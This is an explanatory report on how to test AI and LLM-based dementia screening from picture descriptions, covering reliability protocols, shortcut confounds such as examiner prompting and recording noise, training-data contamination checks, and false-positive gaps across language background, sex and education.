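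A product name isn't enough to identify a model. Kleiman used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, while Xu and colleagues used the August version. Both articles give the exact version, but once the provider withdraws a version, no one can use it to repeat the work. Developers can avoid this problem by using a model whose weights they can download, as Kleiman did when he ran Llama 3 on his university's computers.

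Before switching to a new model version, a developer should score a fixed set of transcripts several times with both versions, because a single pair of scores could differ by chance. If the new version rates everyone half a level higher, moving the cut-off up by half a level corrects for the change. If it ranks the speakers differently, the developer needs to validate it again against diagnoses and human ratings, since the new ranking could be better or worse.

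For patients already under observation, the clinic should also rescore the earlier transcripts with the new version. Otherwise a change in score between visits could come from the patient or from the software. The clinic can only do this if it has kept the transcripts or the recordings. Recordings are preferable because a new speech recogniser can also shift scores.

### A protocol for testing a scorer

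1. **Recruit by severity.** Koo and Li advise at least 30 varied people and three raters for a reliability study. A developer who wants separate results for healthy people, people with MCI and people with dementia should aim for at least 30 in each group, recorded where the system will be used.

2. **Keep the raters blind and independent.** Three trained people score every transcript from the same written rules, without seeing the diagnosis, the MMSE score, the model's output or one another's answers. The developer saves these scores before any meeting to settle disagreements. Each rater then scores a random sample again a few weeks later, which gives a human figure comparable with reruns of a model.

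3. **Fix the software.** The developer records the exact versions of the LLM and speech recogniser, the full prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls how much the output varies between runs. Xu and colleagues set it to 0.2, which allows a little variation. None of these should change during the test.

4. **Repeat the runs.** The model scores each transcript at least five times, on different days. If the finished system will use one run, the developer reports the ICC for one run. If it will average three, the ICC for an average of three is the right one.

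5. **Record everyone twice.** A gap of one to two weeks leaves little time for real decline. The examiner, device and setting stay the same, and half the participants describe a different picture the second time, which helps to separate memory of the picture from general practice.

6. **Report each severity group separately.** For each group, the developer gives the average difference between model and human scores with its sign, the mean absolute error, and the ICC with its form and confidence interval. Kappa at the proposed cut-off should come with the underlying counts, including how many people change from cleared to flagged or back between raters, runs and visits.

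## Testing for shortcuts and for transfer to new clinics

A score can be repeatable and match the diagnosis without measuring cognition. In *Pitfalls and Limits in Automatic Dementia Assessment*, Braun and colleagues predicted dementia on ADReSS using only word count and the age of the interviewer or patient, with accuracies of up to 0.73. On the 48-person test set, that would mean about 35 correct classifications, compared with 41 for the classifier built on Claude's ratings. Simple features like these may therefore account for much of the accuracy that seems to come from language analysis.

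The paper gives this result in one sentence and doesn't specify which inputs produced the 0.73. Because ADReSS is matched on age, the patient's age can't have helped much, and the word counts probably contributed the most.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset without reflecting cognition. Developers can't tell from an accuracy figure whether a classifier relies on a shortcut, so they have to test for each likely one separately.

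### Length and simple word patterns

Description length is hard to classify as a shortcut because it is partly a symptom. Some patients say little because they can't find the words. But healthy people also stop early if they are shy or think they have said enough, and the examiner influences when the description ends. Length also affects other measures. Longer descriptions tend to include more content units, and they repeat more words, which lowers the type-token ratio.

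Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize*, tested whether length remains predictive on unfamiliar data. They trained classifiers on three of four English and Mandarin corpora and tested them on the fourth, holding out each corpus in turn. With length alone, the area under the curve (AUC) averaged 0.58 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.69). Length may therefore be nearly useless in a new corpus even if it helps within another.

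*Morphological Simplification in Alzheimer's Disease* (2026) shows how to check whether a language measure adds information beyond length. The study examined how speakers build words, such as by adding "-ing". After removing the examiner's speech, it fitted a baseline model using age, sex, length, variety of vocabulary and how common the words were, which had an AUC of 0.754. Four groups of word-building measures added information beyond this baseline, but eleven individual measures lost statistical significance.

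The same study recalculated its measures from the first 50 words of each description. The differences between patients and controls correlated at 0.90 with those from the full transcripts, so length doesn't explain most of them. A developer can run the same check on an LLM by having it score only the first 50 words of each description. A content-unit count from 50 words measures how efficiently someone describes the picture, not how completely, so it needs its own comparison with healthy speakers.

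Simple text patterns make another useful baseline. *Alzheimer's Dementia Detection Using Perplexity from Paired Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier that used only four-character strings, such as "cook", and matched the accuracy of the winning team in the ADReSS challenge. Such strings can carry clinical information, since patients name fewer objects. Even so, developers should show that an LLM beats this kind of classifier before they credit its accuracy to an understanding of language.

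### The examiner's influence

In the Pitt corpus, examiners spoke more to patients than to controls. *Is There Anything Else?* (2025) counted examiners' turns in Pitt and in the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study (WLS), which used the same picture.

| | Pitt, control | Pitt, dementia | WLS, control | WLS, impaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average examiner turns | 3.16 | 6.10 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

If the counts of examiner turns are roughly bell-shaped with the published spreads, a randomly chosen Pitt patient would have more examiner turns than a randomly chosen control about 73% of the time. Pitt examiners asked "anything else?" 18 times with patients and 10 times with controls. WLS examiners asked it twice in each group.

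The study then modelled how the link between a patient's language and dementia changes with the examiner's involvement. In Pitt, for speakers who used few pronouns, the predicted probability of dementia rose from about 0.1 to 0.8 as the examiner took more turns. For speakers who used many pronouns, it started at about 0.8 and fell slightly. Low vocabulary variety also became a stronger sign of dementia when the examiner spoke more. The same pronoun count can therefore indicate a different probability of dementia depending on how much the examiner spoke.

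These results don't prove that prompting changed the patients' language, and the paper includes a caveat that the study can't establish cause. Examiners spoke more to people with lower MMSE scores, so impairment may have caused both the prompting and the unusual speech. After an attempt to match patients and controls on examiner turns and education, patients still averaged 4.38 examiner turns and controls 3.34.

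The model classified 67% of the matched Pitt test transcripts correctly but transferred badly to WLS. Only 13% of the WLS speakers it flagged belonged to the impaired group, the same percentage as in the whole sample. Weak labels may explain part of this failure, because the WLS groups came from word-fluency scores, not diagnoses.

Deleting the examiner's words from the transcript removes only part of their influence, because the patient's answers to prompts remain. To exclude those answers, developers can score only what the patient said before the first prompt. They can also train a classifier on the examiner's words alone. If it predicts the diagnosis well, the examiners behaved differently between the diagnostic groups, and the speech score may depend on that difference.

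### Noise in the recording

The most extreme shortcut in Pitt is the background noise in the original audio, which evidently differed between patients and controls. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) extracted the silent parts of each recording, joined them together and trained a speech model on them. The model identified Alzheimer's disease with 98.9% accuracy. The same method reached only 56.7% on ADReSS and 61.3% on ADReSSo, which use cleaned recordings. When the researchers cleaned the Pitt recordings, accuracy fell to 63.1% on the silent parts and from 97.2% to 82% on the full recordings.

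Pitt is probably not unique. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, ran similar tests on five collections of speech from people with other conditions. Classifiers given only the silence often did about as well as those given the full recordings, although some test sets were tiny (about three speakers in one case). In a collection of speech from people who stutter, a classifier used silence alone to identify where each recording was made, with an F1 score of 0.89.

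Cleaning the audio can make a model less accurate on recordings from a new collection. In *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026) trained models on different versions of Pitt and tested them on 56 Cookie Theft recordings from a separate English collection. The model trained on the original, noisy recordings did best, with an average F1 of 0.74 across patients and controls. When testing within Pitt, they found little difference between the original and cleaned recordings, unlike Liu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues retrained their speech model, which may have made it better at learning the noise, while Sun, Chandra and colleagues kept most of theirs fixed.

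Background noise can affect scores even when an LLM receives only text, because the LLM may rate the resulting transcription errors as symptoms. Developers should therefore check whether background noise alone predicts the diagnosis.

### Speech compared with age and sex

*Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening* (Shukla, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues, 2026) compared a speech model with a much simpler one that used only a person's age. The data came from Bridge2AI, a collection of recordings from five sites in the United States and Canada. The speech model had 86 million weights and analysed audio from eight tasks, including a picture description. Both models used the same split of participants into training and test sets.

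| People compared | Number | AUC, speech | AUC, age alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia, all ages | 220 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Dementia, ages 60–80 | 95 | 0.809 | 0.598 |
| Parkinson's disease, all ages | 252 | 0.843 | 0.875 |
| Parkinson's disease, ages 60–80 | 129 | 0.787 | 0.568 |
| Parkinson's disease, matched pairs | 56 | 0.760 | 0.504 |

In the full samples, the speech model did no better than age alone at separating patients with dementia from controls. Adding sex to age didn't help. The patients averaged 75 years old and the controls 45, so almost anything that reveals age would separate them. Restricting the comparison to people aged 60 to 80 removed most of the age gap, and the speech model then did clearly better than age.

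For dementia, that result still has a serious flaw. Among people aged 60 to 80, 48 of the 50 patients with dementia were Canadian and all 45 controls were American, so a model that recognised only the country would classify 93 of the 95 people correctly. With only two American patients, the researchers couldn't match patients to controls, so there is no estimate of how well speech detected dementia independently of country.

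The evidence for Parkinson's disease is better. Shukla and colleagues found an AUC of 0.726 among Americans aged 60 to 80, which they consider their least confounded estimate. Matching 28 patients to controls of similar age and sex gave 0.760, and a model retrained only on people aged 60 to 80 reached 0.798. Some signal of the disease remained, but it was weaker than the original AUC of 0.843 suggested.

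These figures don't apply to transcript scoring. Parkinson's disease affects the muscles used in speech, and a model that analyses sound can detect age from the voice. A transcript contains fewer clues to age, and the age gap in Pitt is about seven years rather than thirty. The same tests can still be used, because any score can be compared with age and sex on the same people and then tested again within a narrow age range.

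Text has the same problem with sites, because transcripts can reveal where they came from through the examiner's habits, the transcription rules or the language spoken. In the PREPARE data, where every Mandarin speaker had MCI, Haghbin and colleagues found that both of their models predicted MCI for every Mandarin recording.

### Removing gender from a classifier

A classifier can also use gender as a clue if dementia is more common among the men or the women in its training data. Sheng, Ding and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking* (2025). In one setting, they sampled Pitt transcripts so that about 83% of the men and 17% of the women in the training data had dementia, and reversed those proportions in the test data. BERT's false positive rates for men and women then differed by 23 percentage points.

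To reduce the gap, the researchers trained two copies of BERT from the same starting point, one to predict dementia and the other to predict gender from healthy people's descriptions. They then identified the weights that changed most in both copies and set them to zero in the dementia classifier. Removing 10% of the weights this way cut the gap from 23 points to 3.

However, dementia detection worsened slightly, with the area under the precision-recall curve falling from 0.83 to 0.80. This measure summarises, across all cut-offs, the share of flagged people who have dementia. Guessing would score 0.50 on these balanced test sets.

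The trade-off looks good but needs to be confirmed on new people. Sheng and colleagues tried many levels of removal and three ways of choosing the weights, so the best result may be partly luck. They also drew 750 examples from the transcripts of only 290 people, so many transcripts appeared more than once. If copies of a transcript were in both the training and test data, both detection figures are too high.

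Developers can't use this method on a commercial LLM whose weights they can't access. A prompted LLM doesn't learn Pitt's gender balance unless the prompt includes examples from Pitt. The risk is greater in a classifier that turns the LLM's ratings into a decision, because developers train it on Pitt. They can test such a classifier on two groups of people, one where dementia is more common among men and one where it is more common among women. Its accuracy should be about the same on both.

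### Whether the LLM has already seen the transcripts

An LLM's training data might include Pitt transcripts. If the transcripts appeared with their diagnoses, the LLM could reproduce a memorized label instead of assessing the description. This problem, called contamination, would make results on Pitt, ADReSS and ADReSSo look better than results on new patients.

The archive's rules make this less likely. Only members with a password can access DementiaBank, and TalkBank's *Ground Rules* prohibit including its data in commercial LLMs. An older version of the rules also prohibits uploading data to web-based systems that don't promise to delete it. But rules can't prevent every copy, and some material is legitimately public, such as the DementiaBank descriptions that Cummings analysed in a journal article.

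The weak results from several prompted models are some evidence against widespread memorisation, because a model that classifies only 52% to 66% of Pitt-derived recordings correctly can't be recalling many of the labels. Other models, or newer versions of the same ones, could still have memorised them.

Developers can run several checks:

- Give the model the opening of a Pitt transcript and ask it to continue word for word. Do the same with unpublished descriptions of the same picture. Many people say "the sink is overflowing", so only long or unusual exact matches suggest memorisation.
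- Give the model just the first ten words and ask for the diagnosis. If it does much better than a simple classifier trained on the same ten words, it may recognise the transcript.
- Keep the opening of a patient's transcript but replace the rest with a healthy person's description. The rating should improve. If it stays the same, the model may be recalling the original speaker.

A model can pass all these checks even if it was trained on the test data. The strongest test uses unpublished recordings made after the model's training ended.

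Pitt and ADReSS share speakers, but ordinary leakage between them is easier to prevent. *Alzheimer's Dementia Detection Using Perplexity from Paired Large Language Models* removed every ADReSS transcript from its additional Pitt data and kept each dataset's test speakers out of the other's training set.

### From Pitt to the Wisconsin recordings

The regression model that Xu and colleagues trained to imitate Claude's Pitt ratings separated the W-ADRC groups only weakly, with Hedges' $g$ between 0.19 and 0.55 on manual transcripts. Compared with the Pitt ratings, this test involved patients with milder impairment, recordings from another centre and a weaker scoring model, all at once.

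The groups differ by 9.4 MMSE points in Pitt and 3.7 in W-ADRC, or 39% as much. If ratings worsen steadily as MMSE scores fall, and vary equally within the groups in both samples, the milder cases alone should shrink $g$ to roughly 39% of its Pitt value.

| Construct | Claude on Pitt | Expected from milder cases | Regression model on W-ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience of information | 1.15 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
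| Semantic categories | 1.05 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| General cognition and perception | 1.04 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Structural language and speech | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Referential cohesion | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Causal and temporal relations | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Mental state language | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The expected values average 0.36 and the observed ones 0.38, so milder impairment alone could account for the whole drop, though this doesn't prove that it did. MMSE scores varied less among the W-ADRC patients than among the Pitt patients. If their speech ratings also varied less, $g$ should have been higher than the expected values in the table, and other causes may have contributed to the drop. Each W-ADRC figure also has a margin of error of about 0.3.

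Xu and colleagues ran the small LLaMA model with the same prompt on both corpora, and its average $g$ fell from 0.31 on Pitt to 0.10 on W-ADRC. Because the scorer didn't change, milder cases or different recordings must have contributed to the drop.

The recordings probably also matter. When Xu and colleagues switched the regression model to automatic transcripts of W-ADRC, $g$ fell from 0.55 to 0.16 for referential cohesion and rose from 0.37 to 0.70 for general cognition. They suggest that the model did poorly because Pitt's poor recordings and W-ADRC's clear ones produce different kinds of transcript. That could explain the fall in referential cohesion, but it doesn't explain why general cognition rose. Ratings that change this much when only the transcripts differ are not ready for use in a new clinic.

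The effect of the weaker model is the hardest to judge, because the paper doesn't report how well the regression model separated the groups in Pitt. Three further comparisons would help to separate the causes:

| Possible cause | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Milder cases | Score Pitt and W-ADRC patients with similar MMSE scores, using the same model |
| Different recordings | Transcribe both corpora under the same rules, then compare people of similar severity |
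| Weaker model | Run Claude and the regression model on Pitt speakers whom the regression model did not train on |

A clinic that can't send recordings to an outside company could also test a larger open model on its own computers. The 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model is a poor guide to what current open models can do.

Even the best W-ADRC result, a $g$ of 0.55, is modest. At that effect size, a randomly chosen patient would get a worse rating than a randomly chosen control about 65% of the time. Age alone would identify the patient in about 69% of such pairs. Xu and colleagues had already adjusted the ratings for age, so they add a little information beyond it.

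### Average and worst results across corpora

How well a model transfers can vary widely between corpora. The best single text model that Lu and colleagues tested had an average AUC of 0.77 on corpora it had not trained on, but its AUC ranged from 0.97 on one Mandarin corpus to 0.52, close to chance, on another. On Pitt it was 0.74.

They also examined 70 speech and language measures and found that 59 pointed in opposite directions in at least two of the four corpora. For example, patients were silent for a larger share of the recording in three corpora and a smaller share in the fourth. A measure unrelated to impairment would show such a conflict by chance seven times in eight, so 70 unrelated measures would produce about 61 conflicts. Many of the 59 may therefore be weak measures rather than strong ones that reverse between corpora. The share of pronouns was higher among impaired speakers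 in all four corpora, which makes it a better candidate for use in new settings.

Combining the text model with four measures chosen from the training corpora raised its worst AUC from 0.52 to 0.615. The 95% interval for that improvement just includes zero, so the result needs confirmation.

### Tests to run, in order

1. Build a demographic baseline. Fit a simple model to age, sex and education, using the same training and test people as the speech score. Report the AUC for demographics, for speech and for both together. If speech adds little, the score isn't ready. Repeat the comparison within a narrow age range.

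2. Build a length baseline from the number of words the patient said and the duration of the recording. Then score everyone's first 50 words and check whether the difference between patients and controls remains.

3. Remove the examiner's speech and score the transcripts again. Then remove everything the patient said after the first prompt. Also try to predict the diagnosis from the examiner's words alone, which should work no better than chance.

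4. Leave one site out. Train on every clinic except one, test on that clinic, and repeat until each has served as the test site. Every site needs both patients and controls. Report the worst result alongside the average, since a clinic will get its own result and not the average one.

5. Test on external data. Fix the prompt, the model versions and the cut-off, then score unpublished recordings from a clinic that played no part in development. Include mild cases, and run the demographic and length baselines on the same people.

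## Comparing errors across language background, accent and education

A screening test that wrongly flags 15% of healthy people could have a false positive rate of 10% among those who grew up speaking English and 30% among the quarter who learned it later. A developer who reports only the overall rate would miss this difference.

### Where differences enter

A healthy person's background can worsen their result at four points:

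| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Picture | The scene shows things the person doesn't know, or knows by another name |
| Transcript | The recogniser makes more mistakes with their accent |
| Score | The scorer treats ordinary features of their speech as symptoms |
| Cut-off | The developer chose it using people who typically score higher |

A British speaker may say "biscuits" and "tap" where an American keyword list has "cookies" and "faucet". Claude has rated informal speech as a deficit, which is a problem at the scoring step.

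Equal word error rates (WERs) rule out only some of these problems. Even if every transcript is perfect, a small difference in average scores between healthy groups can more than double the false positive rate. Suppose healthy native speakers mention 13 content units on average and healthy people who learned English later mention 11.5, with a standard deviation of 2.5 in both groups. A test that flags anyone with nine or fewer units would wrongly flag about 8% of the native speakers and 21% of the others.

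### The Sheffield study

Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues (2026), in *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers*, looked for such differences among 1,395 people in the UK. Each person answered 14 prompts from CognoMemory, an online virtual agent. The prompts included questions about the news and schooldays, word-fluency tasks, two picture descriptions and a reading task. The team recruited 202 healthy multilingual people through community centres in Sheffield and Bradford. These participants spoke Somali, Chinese or languages such as Urdu and Punjabi as well as English, and did the tasks in English.

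The main training data came from 974 people who spoke only English: 56 with dementia, 150 with MCI and 768 healthy people aged 55 to 80. The researchers fine-tuned three small language models on automatic transcripts to sort speakers into those three categories. They tested the models on the multilingual speakers and on 219 other healthy people who spoke only English. Everyone tested was healthy, so any label of MCI or dementia was a false positive.

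| Group | People | Mean age | Labelled MCI | Labelled dementia | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only, younger | 163 | 48 | 8% | 4% | 12% |
| English only, older | 56 | 83 | 11% | 5% | 16% |
| Chinese | 47 | 56 | 18% | 10% | 28% |
| South Asian, Bradford | 51 | 54 | 24% | 7% | 31% |
| South Asian, Sheffield | 50 | 52 | 10% | 25% | 35% |
| Somali | 54 | 41 | 25% | 12% | 37% |

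Overall, the models wrongly flagged 29 of the 219 monolingual speakers (13.2%) and 67 of the 202 multilingual speakers (33.2%). The odds ratio compares the odds of a false positive in the two groups:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{67/135}{29/190} = 3.25$$

The odds ratio for a false positive was 3.25 (95% confidence interval 2.01 to 5.26). The false positive rate was 2.5 times as high, not 3.25 times.

Pahar and colleagues estimated these counts by multiplying average percentages by the group sizes, so the interval is approximate. The groups are also too small to rank. The Wilson interval is about 25% to 50% for the Somali speakers and about 17% to 42% for the Chinese speakers.

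The training method should have helped the multilingual speakers. When the researchers tested one-fifth of a group, they added the other four-fifths to the training data, all labelled healthy. The training data therefore included healthy Somali speakers but no impaired ones. The gap could be wider for a group that is missing from the training data.

The team also predicted MMSE scores. Using words instead of sound reduced the typical error from 1.78 to 1.50 points for monolingual speakers but left it at about 2.4 points for multilingual speakers.

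### Transcription, accent and content

The classifiers used transcripts from NVIDIA's NeMo recogniser. Its word error rate was 39% for healthy monolingual speakers and between 37% and 43% for the four multilingual groups. The two groups at 43% also had the highest false positive rates. But the Chinese speakers had the same word error rate as the healthy monolingual speakers and about twice their false positive rate, so the number of transcription errors can't explain most of the gap in false positive rates.

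Whisper's word error rate was 60% for Somali speakers, compared with 39% for healthy monolingual speakers. Pahar and colleagues found no significant overall difference between monolingual and multilingual speakers (p = 0.14) and concluded that the recognisers perform comparably across the groups. That conclusion is too strong, especially as the team had manual transcripts for only 14 of the 101 South Asian speakers. The 60% error rate is a warning for developers who plan to use Whisper with Somali speakers.

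The study also attributes some of the errors to accent, because the models labelled 25% of the South Asian speakers in Sheffield as having dementia, compared with 7% in Bradford. But these models worked from text, so accent could affect their results only through transcription errors. A separate classifier that analysed the audio showed no significant gap between monolingual and multilingual speakers (p = 0.72), although it was less accurate overall. The Sheffield and Bradford speakers may also have differed in ways other than accent.

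For some prompts, the content of people's answers is a more likely explanation. When asked about the news and their schooldays, people with dementia often named places, while healthy monolingual speakers also named prime ministers. Multilingual South Asian speakers often mentioned Pakistan or Lahore. A classifier that has learned to associate place names with dementia could wrongly flag someone for saying where they went to school. Picture description should reduce this problem because everyone describes the same scene.

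### The picture description results

The 13.2% and 33.2% don't describe performance on picture description alone. The Cookie Theft results are weaker and depend on the training data.

When Pahar and colleagues trained on CognoMemory recordings, the fine-tuned language models showed a significant gap on the Cookie Theft picture (p = 0.04), but a simpler text classifier (p = 0.38) and the sound classifier (p = 0.73) did not.

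They then trained all three types of classifier on the Pitt corpus and tested them on the same CognoMemory picture descriptions. Average accuracy was 0.70 for monolingual speakers and 0.58 for multilingual speakers, and the gap was significant for every type. Everyone tested was healthy, so the average false positive rates were 30% and 42%.

The paper describes the bias as stronger when classifiers are trained on Pitt. The bias was more consistent across those classifiers, but the gap was 12 points, compared with 20 in the main analysis, and the two figures come from different sets of classifiers and prompts. The Pitt-trained classifiers also wrongly flagged nearly a third of healthy monolingual speakers, which is a more obvious problem. These American recordings from the 1980s seem to be a poor basis for screening anyone in Britain today, especially multilingual people.

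### Limits of the Sheffield study

The most serious limitation is that the study has no impaired multilingual participants. Those the team approached did not speak enough English to complete the tasks, so the models' sensitivity for multilingual people is unknown. Models that tend to classify all multilingual speakers as impaired might detect more of those who really are, or they might be responding to language background and still miss many of them. A more lenient cut-off would reduce false positives, but no one knows how many impaired people it would miss.

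Age probably doesn't explain the gap. The multilingual speakers averaged 50 years old. The monolingual test groups averaged 48 and 83, and both had lower false positive rates than every multilingual group. But 50 is young for dementia screening, so the rates could differ among the older people who would normally take the test.

The setting may have contributed, since some multilingual participants completed the tasks in busy community centres with someone helping them, and background noise and other voices were common. Some participants could also have had undiagnosed impairment, in which case the study would have counted correct results as false positives. Undiagnosed impairment is unlikely to explain many of the 67 cases, given an average age of 50.

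The researchers compared the groups on 14 prompts using three methods, which made 42 tests, and did not correct for the number of tests. Twelve tests had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about two. A strict correction leaves only two significant results, both in word-fluency tasks. The evidence for an overall gap is convincing, but the evidence for gaps on particular prompts, including the Cookie Theft picture, is much weaker.

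The study also didn't test a prompted LLM. If a model counts content units, mentioning Lahore can't lower a person's count, but not knowing the English word for "stool" still can.

### Age, sex, education and language in PREPARE

Haghbin and colleagues compared subgroups in the PREPARE data and tried to reduce the differences. They used SpeechCARE, which combines a transcript with the sound of the recording, and an adapted version of Whisper. Both models classify people as healthy, having MCI or having Alzheimer's disease.

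Their main measure is average recall across the three categories, and guessing would score about 33%. A low score can come from missed patients, false alarms or confusion between MCI and Alzheimer's disease, so these results aren't directly comparable with the false positive rates from Sheffield.

This table gives average recall before and after the team's preferred correction for each model:

| Group | SpeechCARE before | SpeechCARE after | Whisper before | Whisper after |
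|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80 | 46.2% | 61.4% | 46.5% | 57.8% |
| Women | 57.7% | 69.9% | 60.2% | 68.1% |
| Men | 57.2% | 62.3% | 60.4% | 62.5% |
| Graduate education | 45.8% | 62.4% | 43.8% | 50.9% |
| English speakers | 57.0% | 66.0% | 62.3% | 67.5% |
| Spanish speakers | 44.5% | 43.2% | 47.9% | 53.6% |

Age made the largest difference at the start. Average recall for the youngest group, aged 46 to 65, was around 80%.

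The most useful correction was frequency reweighting, which gives more weight in training to combinations of group and diagnosis that are rarer than expected:

$$w(a, y) = \frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(a, y)}$$

Here $a$ is the group and $y$ is the diagnosis. Suppose 30% of the people in a dataset are over 80 and 50% are healthy. If age and diagnosis were unrelated, 15% would be both over 80 and healthy. If only 10% are, each person in that 10% gets a weight of 15/10 = 1.5, which weakens the link between old age and impairment that the model could otherwise learn.

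The table's correction is reweighting by language for Whisper, and voice conversion plus reweighting by age for SpeechCARE. Voice conversion creates extra training recordings by making one person's speech sound like another's. It gave Whisper little or no benefit.

These corrections improved results for most groups but widened some gaps. Before the corrections, results for men and women were within half a point of each other in both models. Afterwards, they were better for women by 7.6 points with SpeechCARE and 5.6 with Whisper. The gap between English and Spanish speakers grew from 12.5 to 22.8 points with SpeechCARE and barely changed with Whisper, although Whisper improved for both languages.

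With Whisper, separate cut-offs for each group raised average recall to 59.3% for people over 80 but lowered it to 68.3% for the youngest group. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a model to discard information about a person's group, had little effect.

The language and education comparisons are weak evidence of bias. Nearly all the Spanish speakers were reading sentences aloud, so the difference in task may explain the language gap. The team estimated missing education data from age, gender and language. The test set also had few graduates and only 79 Spanish speakers. As in the study by Taherinezhad and colleagues, the published error bars cover only variation between training runs.

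### Healthy men and women

Gulzar, Riedhammer and colleagues (2026), in *Bias and Fairness in Self-Supervised Acoustic Representations for Cognitive Impairment Detection*, compared subgroups of 229 people from the Pitt corpus. Their classifier used only the sound of Cookie Theft descriptions. These are its specificities before and after the researchers balanced the data:

| Data | Men | Women | 65 and under | Over 65 |
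|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| Equal numbers of patients and controls | 85% | 72% | 84% | 69% |
| Also balanced by sex | 86% | 73% | 79% | 80% |

In the original data, the classifier wrongly flagged 32% of healthy women and 14% of healthy men. One possible reason is that 66% of the women in the sample were impaired, compared with 52% of the men. But the gap only fell from 18 points to 13 after full balancing, so the imbalance doesn't explain all of it. Sheng and colleagues tried to counter this kind of imbalance by removing gender-related weights. The age gap reached 15 points after the first round of balancing and disappeared after the second.

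Each test set in the fully balanced data had only about 12 healthy women, so a 13-point gap amounts to one or two people per test set. The classifier also analysed voices, which differ between men and women more obviously than transcripts do.

A score based on words can favour women instead. In *Adjusting for Sex Improves the Screening Performance of a Digital Cognitive Assessment*, Tröger, Mallick and colleagues tested a commercial speech score based on word fluency and word-list learning in 132 people at a German memory clinic. The unadjusted score wrongly flagged 9 of 42 healthy men and 4 of 44 healthy women, but missed 7 of 26 impaired men and 11 of 20 impaired women. Women tend to do better on verbal tests, so a shared cut-off was too strict for men and too lenient for women.

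Adjusting for age and education raised the AUC from 0.73 to 0.74, and adding sex raised it to 0.80. But at the chosen cut-offs, adding sex reduced correct classifications from 105 to 104. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes the score. The sex difference in their results is in the opposite direction from the one in the Pitt results, so a developer can't assume which sex a new score will favour.

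### How schooling changes healthy descriptions

Healthy people with more schooling tend to describe pictures more fully. In *Picture description in neurologically normal adults*, MacKenzie, Brady and colleagues (2007) found that the number of ideas people expressed accurately and completely rose with education, with or without adjustment for age and gender. Age and gender had no clear effect of their own.

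*Establishing Norm of Connected Speech Measures for Descriptive Discourses in Cantonese‐Speaking Adults* (2025) reports a similar pattern among 149 people who described a drawing of a cat rescue. Among those over 60, the more educated spoke for 55 seconds on average and the less educated for 39. Across all ages, the more educated speakers mentioned more content units, but fewer units per word. Their type-token ratio was also lower, as expected for longer descriptions.

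The direction of the education bias therefore depends on the measure. Counting content units makes healthy people with little schooling look more impaired, while a ratio such as semantic relevance makes highly educated people look worse. Switching from a count to a ratio may reverse the bias instead of removing it.

The reference standard can have the same problem. *Normative data for the Brief Cognitive Screening Battery* gives MMSE scores for 240 healthy older Brazilians. The average was 22.4 among those who had never been to school and 26.7 among those with at least five years of schooling. If scores within each group are roughly normally distributed, a rule that flags anyone scoring 23 or less would flag about 64% of the healthy people without schooling and 3% of those with five years or more. A speech score trained on labels from that rule would learn to treat the language of people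 with little schooling as a sign of impairment.

### Adjusting scores for education

Norms show how healthy people usually score, so that a clinician can compare a patient with similar people. The Brazilian norms use separate tables for different levels of schooling. Other norms use regression, as in *Demographically adjusted normative data among Peruvians with diverse education levels* (2025), which predicts each person's expected score from age, sex and education. Education had the strongest effect of the three. An adjusted score is then

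$$z = \frac{\text{observed score} - \text{expected score}}{\text{standard deviation of healthy people around their expected scores}}$$

Suppose healthy people with four years of schooling mention 10 content units on average and those with 16 years mention 13, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. If two people each mention 9 units, the one with four years of schooling gets a $z$ of −0.5, which is ordinary, and the one with 16 years gets −2, which is unusually low.

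Adjustment reduces false positives among people with little schooling, but it may hide real risk. Venkatachalapathy and Smith point out in *Does Demographic Normalisation Improve the Accuracy of the MoCA and the MMSE* (2025) that age, sex and education are themselves risk factors for MCI and Alzheimer's disease. The Peruvian paper cites a review from Latin America and the Caribbean in which 21.4% of people without formal education had dementia, compared with 9.9% of those with at least one year. *The landscape of dementia in India* (2026) attributes 8% of potentially modifiable dementia risk worldwide to low education, and 22% in India.

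An adjusted score leaves out those differences in prevalence. Suppose a given adjusted score is four times as common among people with dementia as among people without it, whatever their schooling. Someone with that score has about a 52% chance of having dementia if they never went to school, and about 31% if they did. *Methodological innovations in studying marginalized populations in research on neurodegeneration and ageing* (2026) makes a similar point, that adjusted norms compare people with others who share their risk factor, not with the general population.

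Studies of conventional tests support this concern. Sliwinski, Buschke and colleagues (1997) found in *The effect of dementia risk factors* that adjusting a memory test for age and education reduced its sensitivity to dementia by 28%. *Should Cognitive Screening Tests Be Corrected for Age and Education?* reviews evidence that adjusted MMSE scores detected dementia and cognitive impairment no better than raw scores, and sometimes worse. In long-term studies, adjustment also made tests worse at predicting who would develop dementia.

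Sliwinski and colleagues distinguish two purposes. Adjusted scores are appropriate for ranking a person among their peers, but detecting dementia also requires information about risk. They got the best results by using age alongside the memory score instead of removing its influence. A developer could treat education in the same way:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1 \times \text{score} + b_2 \times \text{education}$$

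Here $p$ is the probability of dementia. Less schooling lowers the expected score, which makes a low score weaker evidence of dementia, but less schooling also raises the risk of dementia. The value of $b_2$ reflects the balance between these two effects.

If clinicians diagnosed dementia partly with tests that penalise people with little schooling, this model will overestimate those people's risk. Even with accurate diagnoses, it could wrongly flag more healthy people in the higher-risk group. Developers may have to choose between the most accurate predictions overall and similar false positive rates for every group, so they should report the errors at each level of schooling with and without adjustment.

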